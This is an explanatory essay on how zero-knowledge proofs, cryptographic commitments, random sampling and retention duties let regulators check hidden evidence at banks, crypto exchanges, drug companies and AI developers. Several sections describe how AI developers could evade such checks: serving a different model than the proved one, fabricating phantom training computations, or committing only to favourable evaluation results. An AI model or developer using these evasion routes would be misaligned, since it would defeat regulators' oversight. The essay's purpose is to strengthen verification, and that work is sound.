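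Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that, without proofs for the individual answers, a firm could keep proving facts about the approved model while using a different one to serve customers. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran their emissions controls differently during official tests. The proof would not reveal a change of model, so the regulator also needs evidence about which model is running.

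### What the regulator should believe afterwards

The simulator makes it possible to calculate exactly how a valid proof should change a regulator's beliefs. Let e be one possible state of the hidden evidence, and t the record that the regulator holds after the proof. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of e:

P(e | t) = P(t | e) × P(e) / P(t)

The simulator can produce a record like t without knowing e. Among all the states that meet the predicate, P(t | e) must therefore be the same, or the record would reveal something about which state was the true one. Soundness makes P(t | e) practically zero for states that fail the predicate. The common factor cancels, leaving:

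P(e | t) = P(e) / P(predicate holds), if e meets the predicate, and 0 otherwise

A valid proof lets the regulator rule out the states that fail the predicate and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Suppose a regulator thinks a bank with unusual profits is twice as likely to be hiding fraud as to have made a clerical error, and both are compatible with the predicate. After the proof, fraud is still exactly twice as likely as error. For most practical systems, this result assumes that the regulator has realistic computing power, which is true of every regulator.

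A valid proof therefore cannot reveal a problem that regulators did not anticipate. They may still learn something from circumstances outside the proof, such as a firm taking three months to produce a proof that its competitors produced in a day. They also learn something when a firm fails to produce a proof at all.

### Twenty possible faults

Suppose that a firm may have any of 20 independent faults, each with a 5% chance, and that the regulator has predicates for 12 of them. Before any checks, the chance that the firm has at least one fault is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

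The firm will be free of all 12 listed faults, and so able to prove all 12 predicates, about 54% of the time. In the other 46% of cases it will fail to prove at least one, and the regulator will learn that something is wrong without seeing a single file. If all 12 proofs succeed, the chance that the firm has at least one fault falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, because each of the eight unlisted faults still has a 5% chance.

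Suppose an inspector visits the firm and has a 50% chance of spotting each of those eight faults if it is present. The chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%, and when she does, she can say what it is. If she finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is 1 − (0.95/0.975)⁸, or 19%. The result depends heavily on her skill. An inspector with only a 10% chance of spotting each fault finds something in 4% of cases, and if she finds nothing, the remaining chance is 31%, only slightly lower than with the proofs alone.

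Real faults are rarely independent, because a badly run firm tends to have several. Suppose that half of firms are careful, with a 1% chance of each fault, and half are careless, with a 9% chance. The average is still 5%. Twelve valid proofs suggest that the firm is probably careful, and the chance of at least one unlisted fault falls from 30% to 20%. Proofs can therefore give indirect evidence about unlisted faults, but that evidence depends on the regulator's prior belief that faults occur together, and it doesn't show which fault to look for. Correlation also makes inspection more useful, because finding one fault is a good reason to look for others. If the inspector finds one of the unlisted faults after all 12 proofs have succeeded, the chance that the firm is careless rises from 27% to about three-quarters.

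Correlation can also work against the regulator. A firm that knows the 12 predicates may move staff and money towards satisfying them and neglect everything else. If that raises the chance of each unlisted fault from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one such fault after 12 valid proofs is 49%. The banks that arranged credit lines of just under a year behaved similarly.

### Writing a longer list

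A regulator can reduce the 34% by writing more predicates. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried to turn American guidance on how banks should manage their models into statements that a bank could prove. They drew up nine requirements and tested two on real mortgage applications from 2022. One test measured the gap in approval rates between groups of applicants, and the other how well the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. Each test used 32 proofs to cover 32,768 applications. Each proof took under 4 seconds for the approval gap and about 15 seconds for the probabilities.

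Eight of the nine requirements came from the guidance. Uddin and colleagues added the ninth, that banks disclose how they prepare their data, after a proof failed unexpectedly during the experiment. They traced the failure to a placeholder code in the data that the software was treating as a real, extreme value. The code had also distorted the fairness measure. The team cleaned the data according to a published rule.

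Trying to produce a proof exposed a fault that nobody had listed, which suggests that attempting a proof has some value beyond the proof itself. But the people who diagnosed the fault could inspect the data. At a real bank, the staff would have seen the failure and the regulator would not, so the staff could have got the software working again without mentioning that the fairness figure had been wrong.

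Some requirements also lose much of their content when they become predicates. Under the guidance, someone independent of a model's developers should validate the model. In the proposed design, the bank would prove this mainly with a digital signature, which shows that a validator signed but not how carefully they examined the model.

### Choosing questions along the way

A regulator could ask for one proof and use the answer to choose the next. This is a serious reply to the conditioning argument, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million. A regulator who suspected a scheme like the forty shell companies that share an address could ask whether any address appears more than five times among the borrowers. If none did, the bank could prove it.

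A regulator will have difficulty finding a reason for suspicion in the proofs alone. An inspector who reads a hotel's emails to its bank may come across a lead by chance, but twelve valid proofs contain nothing to follow up. Leads have to come from elsewhere, such as a whistle-blower or a comparison with other banks. Adaptive questioning is therefore most useful to an agency that has good outside information, the legal power to demand new proofs and an assurance that the firm still has the original evidence.

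Asking for more proofs also reveals more of the information they were meant to keep secret. If a regulator asks whether bad loans exceed 4% of the total, then 2%, then 3%, it soon narrows down the figure. Uddin and colleagues count each threshold proof as revealing one bit of information, and leave the combined effect of many such proofs to later work.

Firms can also prepare for questions they see coming, so a regulator may prefer to surprise them. It can wait to reveal the predicate until the firm has committed to its evidence, but it must reveal it eventually because the firm has to know what it is proving. In the design by Uddin and colleagues, a random value determines which records the bank must use, so the bank cannot pick the flattering ones. Their experiment used a fixed, published value, and the live version remains a proposal.

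In the example with 20 faults, suppose the regulator can state predicates for all of them but has time to check only 12, which it picks at random after the firm has committed. The firm no longer knows which eight it can safely neglect, so the 49% should fall back towards 34%. Checking at random is a good defence against a firm that games the test, but it doesn't help with faults that the regulator could not have stated as predicates.

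### Proving that a search found nothing

The strongest reply uses a broader predicate. The regulator specifies a program that searches for anything unusual, and the firm proves that the program ran on all of its records and flagged none of them. The regulator doesn't have to list the faults in advance, but a fault must be unusual in some way that the program measures to be detected.

This works better than the conditioning argument might suggest, because a regulator with a good program can rule out many faults it never thought of. If the program catches each of the eight unlisted faults half the time, it performs as well as the inspector in the example. It raises an alarm in 18% of cases, and if it raises none, the remaining chance of a fault is 19%. The mathematics is the same because "this program flags nothing" is also a predicate, and the regulator conditions on it in the usual way.

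The approach becomes harder to use when the program flags something. In a book of a million loans, a program that flags one loan in ten thousand will produce about a hundred warnings even at an honest bank, so the bank can never prove that there were none. It might prove that there were fewer than 150, but a serious fraud could be among them. Somebody has to look at the flagged loans and decide which are innocent. Either the bank's staff do this, and the regulator is relying on the bank's account again, or the regulator does it and is inspecting evidence, though only a small part of it.

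That may still be a sensible compromise, with the firm opening a hundred files and keeping the other 999,900 private. But a person has to notice any problems by reading the files, while the proof ensures that the firm has handed over the right ones. A firm with a copy of the program can also adjust its records until the warnings stop, so the regulator would need to withhold the program until the firm had committed to its data.

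### Can proofs replace access to the model?

Policharla's claim that proofs can emulate white-box access is right in one sense. If an auditor with full access would run a program on the weights and training data, the firm can run it instead, disclose the output and prove that the output is correct. The auditor can then choose another program based on the result, and so on. In principle, auditors can carry out any examination this way if they can write each step as a program.

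But people with full access also do things that they could not have written down beforehand. In Policharla's own account, such an auditor would inspect the training data to make sure they were "sufficiently representative". An auditor might begin by reading a few hundred records. The firm could reproduce this step by disclosing a few hundred random records with a proof that it had chosen them fairly, but the auditor would then be reading the records themselves. A proof can guarantee that an answer is true, but it cannot let a regulator notice something in the evidence while keeping it secret, because whatever the regulator notices must first reach them in some form.

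The demonstration behind the claim, by Garg and colleagues, was also modest. It covered logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and required roughly 4,000 times as much computation as training alone. They reported that the part of the proof that depends on the data took about an hour to compute, for a model that trains in two or three seconds.

### When the answer depends on a person

All of these replies assume that a computer can evaluate the predicate. Many supervisory questions, such as whether a struggling hotel is likely to repay its loan, need human judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims of this type. In one example, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that he or she is fit to work at heights. The employer wants assurance that this is correct but has no right to see the records, and checking the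 conclusion takes a physician's judgment. The paper treats the physician as an oracle, meaning an outside source of answers that a calculation can consult but not reproduce.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no zero-knowledge method can work for every claim that depends on an oracle, even if both sides may spend far longer on the proof than the original calculation took. In a version of their argument, the oracle is a vast table of random test results, with a row for every possible molecule and a column for each of many laboratory tests. A company claims to know a molecule that passes every test, but wants to keep the molecule secret. A cheat could choose any molecule, pretend that it had passed, and send exactly the messages that an honest company would send. The verifier can tell the two apart only by ordering a test on the molecule, and to do that it has to know what the molecule is.

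The theorem rules out a universal method, but methods may still exist for particular claims. It also assumes random test results, which have less structure than most real ones. Even so, it is a reason for caution about applying zero-knowledge proofs to judgments such as "adequate" or "unlikely to repay".

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a solution, which is for the oracle to sign each of its answers digitally. A zero-knowledge proof is then possible for every such claim, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The physician reads the records and signs a judgment. The AI system then proves that genuine signatures support its conclusion, and the employer sees none of the records.

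However, the physician has now inspected the evidence, and the employer has to trust the physician. This resembles the delegation in *Morgan*, but the physician's signed answers, unlike a subordinate's report, cover only the questions built into the calculation. A physician who notices signs of a different illness can't report them through the proof. An agency using this method would need to give its signers a separate way to report what they had seen.

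### False inputs and missing records

A proof about hidden evidence is reliable only if the evidence is reliable. Cryptocurrency exchanges are a clear example, because customers deposit money with them and cannot see whether it is still there. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, several competitors published proofs of reserves.

An exchange shows that it controls certain coins, for instance by signing a message with the keys to its accounts on the public ledger. It then combines all its customers' balances into a single commitment and publishes the total. Each customer can check that the commitment includes their own balance. If the coins are worth at least as much as the total, the exchange appears solvent. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes a zero-knowledge version for Bitcoin exchanges that hides the individual balances, the totals and the exchange's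 own addresses.

The exchange can cheat without breaking the cryptography. It can borrow coins for a day, prove that it controls them and give them back. It can also leave customers out of the total, and only those customers can notice. If it leaves out 100 people, and each has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that anybody catches it is 63%. The risk is much lower if it picks dormant accounts. No customer's check will reveal that it left out a large bank loan, because the loan was never in anybody's account.

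In March 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and provide no meaningful assurance. The reports may not cover what an exchange owes or show whether it borrowed the assets, and they describe a single moment, so the exchange could lend the assets out the next day. The warning concerned reports by accountants and other outside firms, not zero-knowledge proofs in particular, but even a flawless proof computed from the same records would have the same defects.

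Regulators can reduce the risk of false inputs by approving the data in advance, as in the credit-score audit that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe. This is useful for testing a credit model on a standard set of applicants, but less so for the loans the bank actually made, which nobody outside the bank has checked.

Missing records are harder to deal with, because a proof about a set of records cannot show that the set is complete. Someone outside the firm has to know how many records there should be. Tax authorities and clearing houses often know, and a regulator with access to their data could require the firm's totals to match. If the SEC had checked Madoff's trades this way, it would have found that they did not exist.

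The same problem arises in training AI models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that a developer could fabricate a consistent record of "phantom computations" that never took place. They propose that the auditor install its own device to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic between the developer's computers. The developer's proofs would then have to agree with what the device recorded. This would be strong evidence, but the auditor would first need physical access to the data centre.

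### What proofs cost for large AI models

For a small credit model, the time needed to generate a proof hardly matters. Scaramuzza and colleagues took about 0.6 seconds to prove one output of a model with 110 parameters. That was roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model, but few banks would object to such a short wait for an audit.

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs seemed impractical for large language models. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci) still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive.

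In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider using the system commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and keeps the weights hidden.

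*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares the two. On one high-end chip, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, proofs for a million requests of 1,024 tokens each would occupy the chip for about 107 days. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of text. A provider can have every token of a reply checked, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not detect when a provider has cut a reply short.

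Sable covers the whole reply, including where the model stops. For models with about 30 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text, and a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

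Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic and sometimes gives different outputs. FlashProve's version chooses a different next token from the standard model at 7% to 9% of positions in two sets of test text. A regulator would therefore have to make sure that the company serves customers with the whole-number version, which is the one the proofs cover. Even then, a proof would show only which model had answered, not whether the answer was dangerous.

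Proving how a company trained its model is much further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, each covering a sample of 512 tokens. One proof for the largest model took about 131 seconds. At that rate, covering a trillion tokens of training data would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment, so any practical scheme has to rely on spot checks.

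Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose such a scheme for the largest models. An earlier estimate had put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times. In their design, the developer would record cryptographic fingerprints of its calculations during training and prove only the steps that an auditor chose to challenge. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list thirteen unsolved problems, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that accounts for a growing share of what leading models can do.

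Spot checks are good at catching widespread cheating. If a developer falsified 1% of its training steps, 300 random challenges would expose it about 95% of the time, but they would almost certainly miss tampering with one step in a million.

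## How commitments keep evidence available for later questions

A regulator who relies on a zero-knowledge proof has to know what to ask before the firm can answer. If the firm makes a commitment, its evidence is fixed from then on, and the regulator can choose the question later while learning nothing about the evidence in the meantime.

### How a firm commits to its records

The firm runs its records through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and it should be infeasible to recover the file from the hash or to find two files with the same hash. The firm gives the hash to the regulator and keeps the file. If the regulator later demands the file, it hashes the copy it receives and compares the result with the earlier hash. A match shows that the firm has not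 changed the file since it gave the regulator the hash.

A plain hash can give away a short record. If the record shows only whether a borrower has defaulted, the regulator can hash both possible answers and see which one matches. The firm therefore adds a long random number before hashing, and reveals that number only when it opens the record. In the notation of *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026):

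com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the record, ρ is the random number and com is the value the regulator receives. The scheme is hiding if com leaks nothing about m, which protects the firm's secrets. It is binding if the firm cannot feasibly open the same com to a different record, which protects the regulator from a later substitution.

A commitment has to stay binding for as long as the regulator might want to open the records, and cryptography can weaken over time. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that British officials confirmed a new discovery affecting algorithms in current use but declined to identify them. Nothing in that report suggests that hash functions are affected. An agency that stores commitments for many years can have firms commit to the same records again with a newer hash function while the old one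 is still sound.

### Opening one record without the rest

If a bank hashes its whole loan book as one file, it has to open everything or nothing. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem. Suppose the bank has four loans. It commits to each one separately, which gives the values h1, h2, h3 and h4, and then hashes them in pairs:

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

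The regulator receives only the root. To open the third loan, the bank gives the regulator that loan, its random number, h4 and h12. The regulator computes h3 from the loan and its random number, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If the result equals the root on file, the third loan is the one the bank committed to. The regulator learns nothing about the other three loans. Each level of the tree halves the number of values, so a bank with a million loans supplies only about 20 hashes to open one of them.

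The regulator can ask for loan number 614,202 but can't know whether it is worth examining. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests that the firm also supply a list describing what each group of hashes contains. The regulator need not trust the list, because opening a group would expose a false description.

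### Putting next year's question to this year's evidence

Suppose a bank commits to its loan book every December, and the following June a whistle-blower reports that dozens of borrowers share one address. The regulator was not testing for shared addresses in December, but it can still demand the December addresses, and the bank cannot change them before handing them over without being detected. Similarly, if New York's medical examiner's office had committed to the version of its DNA software that the state subcommittee approved, the defence expert could have checked whether that version contained the function that discarded data.

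Cankaya makes a similar argument about AI. If inspectors can search old records with newer software, a cheat has to prepare records that will withstand tests nobody has written yet.

These benefits depend on someone having the legal power to make the firm open its records. Without that power, the regulator holds a hash it can't use. The firm must also keep the records, because nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its hash. In Cankaya's design, a firm that cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the check. This rule is sensible, but the penalty for failing must be at least as heavy as the penalty for anything the record might have shown. Otherwise, a firm with something to hide has a reason to delete the file. Honest firms also lose files, and a single corrupted bit changes a hash, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to tell a malfunction from fraud.

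A regulator can check that records still exist before it needs them. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues designed such a check in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* for customers of storage companies, who may suspect that a company has discarded files nobody reads. The customer asks the company to prove that it still holds randomly chosen blocks of a file, and doesn't have to download them. If the company has damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, a check of 460 blocks will detect this more than 99% of the time. The customer can also store the file with some redundancy, so that small losses can be repaired. The customer prepares the file before handing it over, so a regulator that has never held the file would need the firm to prepare it under supervision.

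Finally, something such as a tip or an unexpected loss has to prompt the question, because hashes, like valid proofs, contain no leads.

The firm does not always have to show the regulator the records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which an AI developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the data and weights. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, the system can support checks for censorship and copyright infringement. A regulator using it could ask a new yes-or-no question about old evidence, but would learn only the answer.

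### What a random sample can find

A regulator without a lead can open records at random. If a share p of the records is faulty and the regulator opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one faulty record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The total number of records hardly matters, provided it is much larger than n.

| Share of records at fault | Chance that 299 openings include one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
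|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Factory inspectors use the same arithmetic. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* explains that testing 299 items without a failure gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of the items are good.

As with surprise predicates, the regulator must choose the sample after the firm has committed. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking AI training, explicitly requires this.

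Even a large random sample can miss rare errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 randomly chosen values from a calculation, which would miss an error affecting 1% of the values once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the error affected 0.01% of the values, a sample of the same size would miss it 63% of the time.

Rare faults can be the most serious. Suppose 100 of a bank's million loans are fraudulent but account for 5% of the money lent. A random sample of 299 loans will miss them all 97% of the time. If the regulator instead picks 299 euros at random from the money lent and opens the loan each belongs to, it will almost certainly find a fraudulent one. This works because a loan's size indicates how much damage it could do. A regulator looking for a few harmful documents in an AI model's training data has no comparable measure to guide its sampling.

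Some faults, such as the forty shell companies that share an address, do not appear in any single record. If the bank has a million borrowers, the chance that 299 randomly opened records include at least two of the forty is less than one in ten thousand.

The reader must also recognise a fault when she sees it. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor may examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. If 1% of the records are faulty and the reader recognises half of the faults she sees, her chance of finding at least one by opening 299 records falls from 95% to 78%. If the fault is too unfamiliar for her ever to recognise, a larger sample will not help. The committed records must also contain enough information for her to judge, and a line in a loan book is much less informative than the letters and emails that bank inspectors read.

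### Records left out of the commitment

A bank could leave 100,000 loans out of its hash tree, and every loan it later disclosed would still match the root. The audit standard describes the same problem. Auditors often ask a company's customers to confirm the debts recorded in its books, but this cannot reveal debts the company never recorded.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that links records in a chain. Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so changing one entry invalidates every later hash. A developer therefore cannot quietly remove an embarrassing entry, but the chain does not reveal an event the developer never recorded. According to the paper, these checks show only that the records are intact, not that the developer carried out the training correctly.

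A firm might also commit to two versions of its books and decide later which one to open. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only one root from each firm for each date.

As with proofs, the regulator can catch missing records only with help from a source outside the firm's control. For AI, Cankaya proposes devices that hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of computers, whether or not the developer considers it important. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a processor in a tamper-proof case that records an AI chip's activity and wipes its secrets if somebody breaks in. Neither device can record work done on computers that don't have it installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar way of recording traffic and excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

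### Retention duties and trial registers

Regulators required evidence to be kept for later questions long before they could use hash trees. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that regulators of clinical trials and finance already expect to be able to inspect a record of important operations months or years later. American securities brokers, for instance, must keep their business messages for at least three years.

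A retention duty makes a firm keep its records and usually comes with a power to demand them, but the regulator may not notice if the firm has altered a file. A commitment, such as a hash of the file, reveals the alteration but does not oblige anyone to keep the file, so the two complement each other. Neither can recover a record that the firm never saved. Since 2021 American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on private messaging apps and the firms did not save the messages.

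Trial registration is a form of commitment. Before or soon after a clinical trial begins, its sponsor enters on a public register what the trial will measure and how many people it will enrol. This binds the sponsor because anyone can compare the original entry with the reported results. If the sponsor promised to count heart attacks and later reports only a fall in blood pressure, readers can see the switch.

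Registering a trial fixes its question before the data exist, which stops a company from choosing whichever question suits its results. But registration does not preserve the patient-level data for a regulator who later thinks of a better question. A hash of the data commits the company to those data before anyone has thought of the question. Registration also helps show whether the evidence is complete, because the entry remains as evidence that a trial was planned even if its results are never reported.

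### Committed records of AI training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out an influential plan for applying these ideas to large AI models. At random moments, each chip would save a hash of the part of the model's weights that it held in memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and intermediate weights, and give inspectors only hashes of it. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips and require a transcript that explained each hash they found. Computers that both sides trusted would then rerun short segments of the training, so inspectors could check the transcript without reading it.

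Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, with a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days of its end. The estimate depends on a reliable register of who owns each chip. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit also suggested that companies start publishing hashed transcripts voluntarily, while noting that this would not prove they had trained no other models.

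The plan gives inspectors an advantage because the developer must commit to its transcript without knowing how they will test it. Inspectors can build up secret tests, much as the nuclear agency keeps some of its methods secret. But Shavit had no provably secure way to detect a forged transcript. One partial defence was to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and much of the data is generated during training.

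In the spot-check scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, an auditor would sign the end of the developer's chain of hashes before revealing which steps to check. The hashes need little storage, but the evidence behind them needs much more. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. The plan keeps a rolling window of steps; 100 steps need 81 terabytes, and 100,000 would need 81 petabytes. A regulator who thought of a question months later could examine an old step only if the developer had kept everything or could reproduce that step exactly from a saved checkpoint.

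*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At each update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and links them to the previous entry. It also reruns about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared procedure produced the recorded result. The system slowed training of the 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. People can later use the record to check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data, even if nobody had thought of that text during training.

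The 1% check, like any random sample, can easily miss tampering that affects only a few updates. If a developer slips undeclared data into 299 updates, the system has about a 95% chance of catching it, but with ten updates the chance is only about 10%. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly through training in their main tests, so those tests do not show how well the system catches a short burst. The practical version also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its output. That assumption may be reasonable for the academic researchers they designed the system for, but a regulator facing a wealthy company would want stronger protection.

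### Committing to evaluation results

Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, and a regulator may later doubt the results. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a model for a developer and issues a signed list of hashes of the dataset, the finished model and its performance measurements. Anyone who later receives one of these files can check it against the list.

How much a regulator can learn later depends on what the developer committed to. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. If it committed only to that figure, the regulator can confirm that the figure has not changed. If it committed to every request and reply, the regulator can return to them a year later and ask whether the model refused in English but complied in Welsh, or whether the grading software counted evasive answers as refusals.

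The company could still run ten tests and commit only to the nine that went well. A possible remedy, modeled on trial registration, is to make the company register each test before running it, so that a missing result would be visible.

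## Summaries and patient-level data in drug regulation

Drug regulators depend heavily on summaries. A company that wants to sell a new medicine tests it on hundreds or thousands of people, then sends regulators a report in which its staff have decided what to count and how to group it. Such a report can mislead even if every figure in it is true.

Suppose a company gives a new diabetes drug to 1,000 patients and an older drug to another 1,000. It reports 30 serious adverse events in each group. Six of the events on the new drug were liver failures, and nobody on the older drug had one. By chance, patients on the older drug had six more hip fractures, which made the totals equal. A regulator who sees only the totals has no reason to ask about liver failure.

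The company may have overlooked something in its data rather than hidden it. Jim Slattery, a statistician at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), writes in his part of Koenig, Slattery and colleagues' *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* (2014) that no single group of analysts, however clever, will extract everything of clinical value from a trial. He thinks this is especially true of side effects, because nobody may think to ask the right question until the drug has been on sale for some time.

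### Why silence should count as bad news

An argument from economics suggests that regulators need not worry much about selective reporting. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It applies when a firm can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, for instance because the regulator can check any figure the firm reports.

Imagine that drugs have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each company knows its own drug's score. If no company reported its score, the regulator would assume the average, 50. Every company with a score above 50 would then gain by reporting it. The companies still silent would have scores between 0 and 50, so the regulator would now assume 25 for each of them, and those above 25 would gain by reporting too. In general, if the silent companies are those with scores up to t, the regulator's estimate for them is:

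E(score | silence) = t / 2

As long as t is above 0, a company with a score just below t does better by reporting it, so t keeps falling until it reaches 0. Every company except perhaps the very worst then reports its score, and the regulator is right to assume that a silent company has the lowest possible score. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument assumes that reporting costs little and that the regulator knows the company has the figure. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, shows how the second assumption can fail. In *Rosiglitazone*, Cohen (2010) describes a *New York Times* report that the drug's maker, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had secretly compared it with a rival drug, pioglitazone, and seen clear signs that rosiglitazone was riskier for the heart. According to the newspaper, the company neither posted the results nor sent them to American regulators. An employee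 wrote that, at senior managers' request, the data "should not see the light of day" outside the company. GSK replied that lawyers suing it had released documents selectively and out of context. Whoever is right, a regulator cannot hold a company's silence against it unless it knows there was a trial. A public register of trials solves this part of the problem.

### When the regulator does not know what is missing

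Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have studied a more basic obstacle, which they call unawareness. A person is unaware of a possibility if they have never thought of it, which is different from judging it unlikely. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* (2021) shows that unravelling occurs when everybody is aware of every relevant dimension, and that it can fail when the person receiving the information is not.

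Suppose a drug scores 80 for controlling blood sugar, 70 for heart safety and 5 for liver safety, and the company reports only the first two scores. One reviewer knows that drugs of this type can damage the liver, so she notices the missing score, assumes the worst and refuses approval. Her colleague has never heard of such damage, so he expects only two scores and regards the report as complete. He would have been just as suspicious as she was if the heart score had been missing, so his mistake isn't due to gullibility.

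A regulator who knows that there are dangers nobody has thought of can ask for every adverse event instead of only the ones that worry her, and drug regulators do ask for this. But if the company groups the events before sending them, the six liver failures are again hidden in a total of 30. To look for a danger she cannot name, she has to ask for the ungrouped records. This is the best theoretical argument for giving regulators patient-level data, and it applies equally to the summaries of safety tests that AI developers file under recent laws.

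### Two agencies with different habits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required companies to hand over individual patients' case reports since the 1950s, according to Cohen. Koenig and colleagues write that the FDA's large statistics department routinely re-analyses the data from pivotal trials, the ones on which an approval mainly depends.

European regulators have relied much more on the company's own account. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*, a review of how trial results reach the people who use them, describes European submissions as mainly text, with aggregate results based on the applicant's statistical analysis. Bo Odlind, who led EMA's assessment when GSK's predecessor first applied to sell rosiglitazone, told Cohen that the agency starts from the study summaries and asks for more data if it sees fit. Companies sometimes send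 individual patients' data, but as listings in PDF files, which reviewers cannot easily sort or use to recalculate results. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* acknowledges that this format can hinder analysis.

EMA already has the legal power to request the underlying data. But as with a firm's commitment to its records, something has to prompt the request, and a well-written summary may contain nothing that does. A regulator also has little reason to request a dataset if it has nobody to analyse it, and Koenig and colleagues describe Europe's supply of regulatory statisticians as rather limited.

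### What a reviewer can do with each kind of evidence

A reviewer with only the study report can still check whether the company measured what it had promised to measure, look for patients who started the trial but are missing from the results, and compare the figures with those for similar drugs. She can also combine the results of many trials in a meta-analysis. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski, working outside any agency, did this for rosiglitazone using summaries that GSK had posted online. GSK had been obliged to post summaries of its trials after New York State sued it over a different drug. Nissen and Wolski found a 43% higher risk of heart attack.

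This case favours summaries, at least when anyone can read them, because the thin evidence made public had more effect than the FDA's private access to better evidence. The agency had received GSK's own meta-analysis in 2006, which found a 31% increase in events caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and critics later accused it of sitting on the analysis. Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told Cohen that the posted results "really broke the case wide open".

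With a structured file of patient-level data, a reviewer can repeat the company's main calculation and then change it. She can count patients who dropped out as failures, regroup the side effects, or separate older patients from younger ones. She can also look for patterns in a single patient's results. For example, a sharp rise in certain liver enzymes together with a rise in bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally clears, is a warning sign of severe liver injury. Two patients with both signs would barely move the averages for a group of 1,000, but they would stand out on a chart with one dot per patient.

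Even a file of patient-level data is partly a summary. If it shows a zero for a patient in the column for heart attacks, that patient may still have mentioned chest pain. A doctor at the trial site would then have decided whether to write it down, someone else whether to refer it to a panel of specialists, and the panel whether it was a heart attack. To check those decisions, the reviewer needs the case report forms that the site's staff filled in for each patient, and somebody has to visit the site to compare those forms with the hospital's records.

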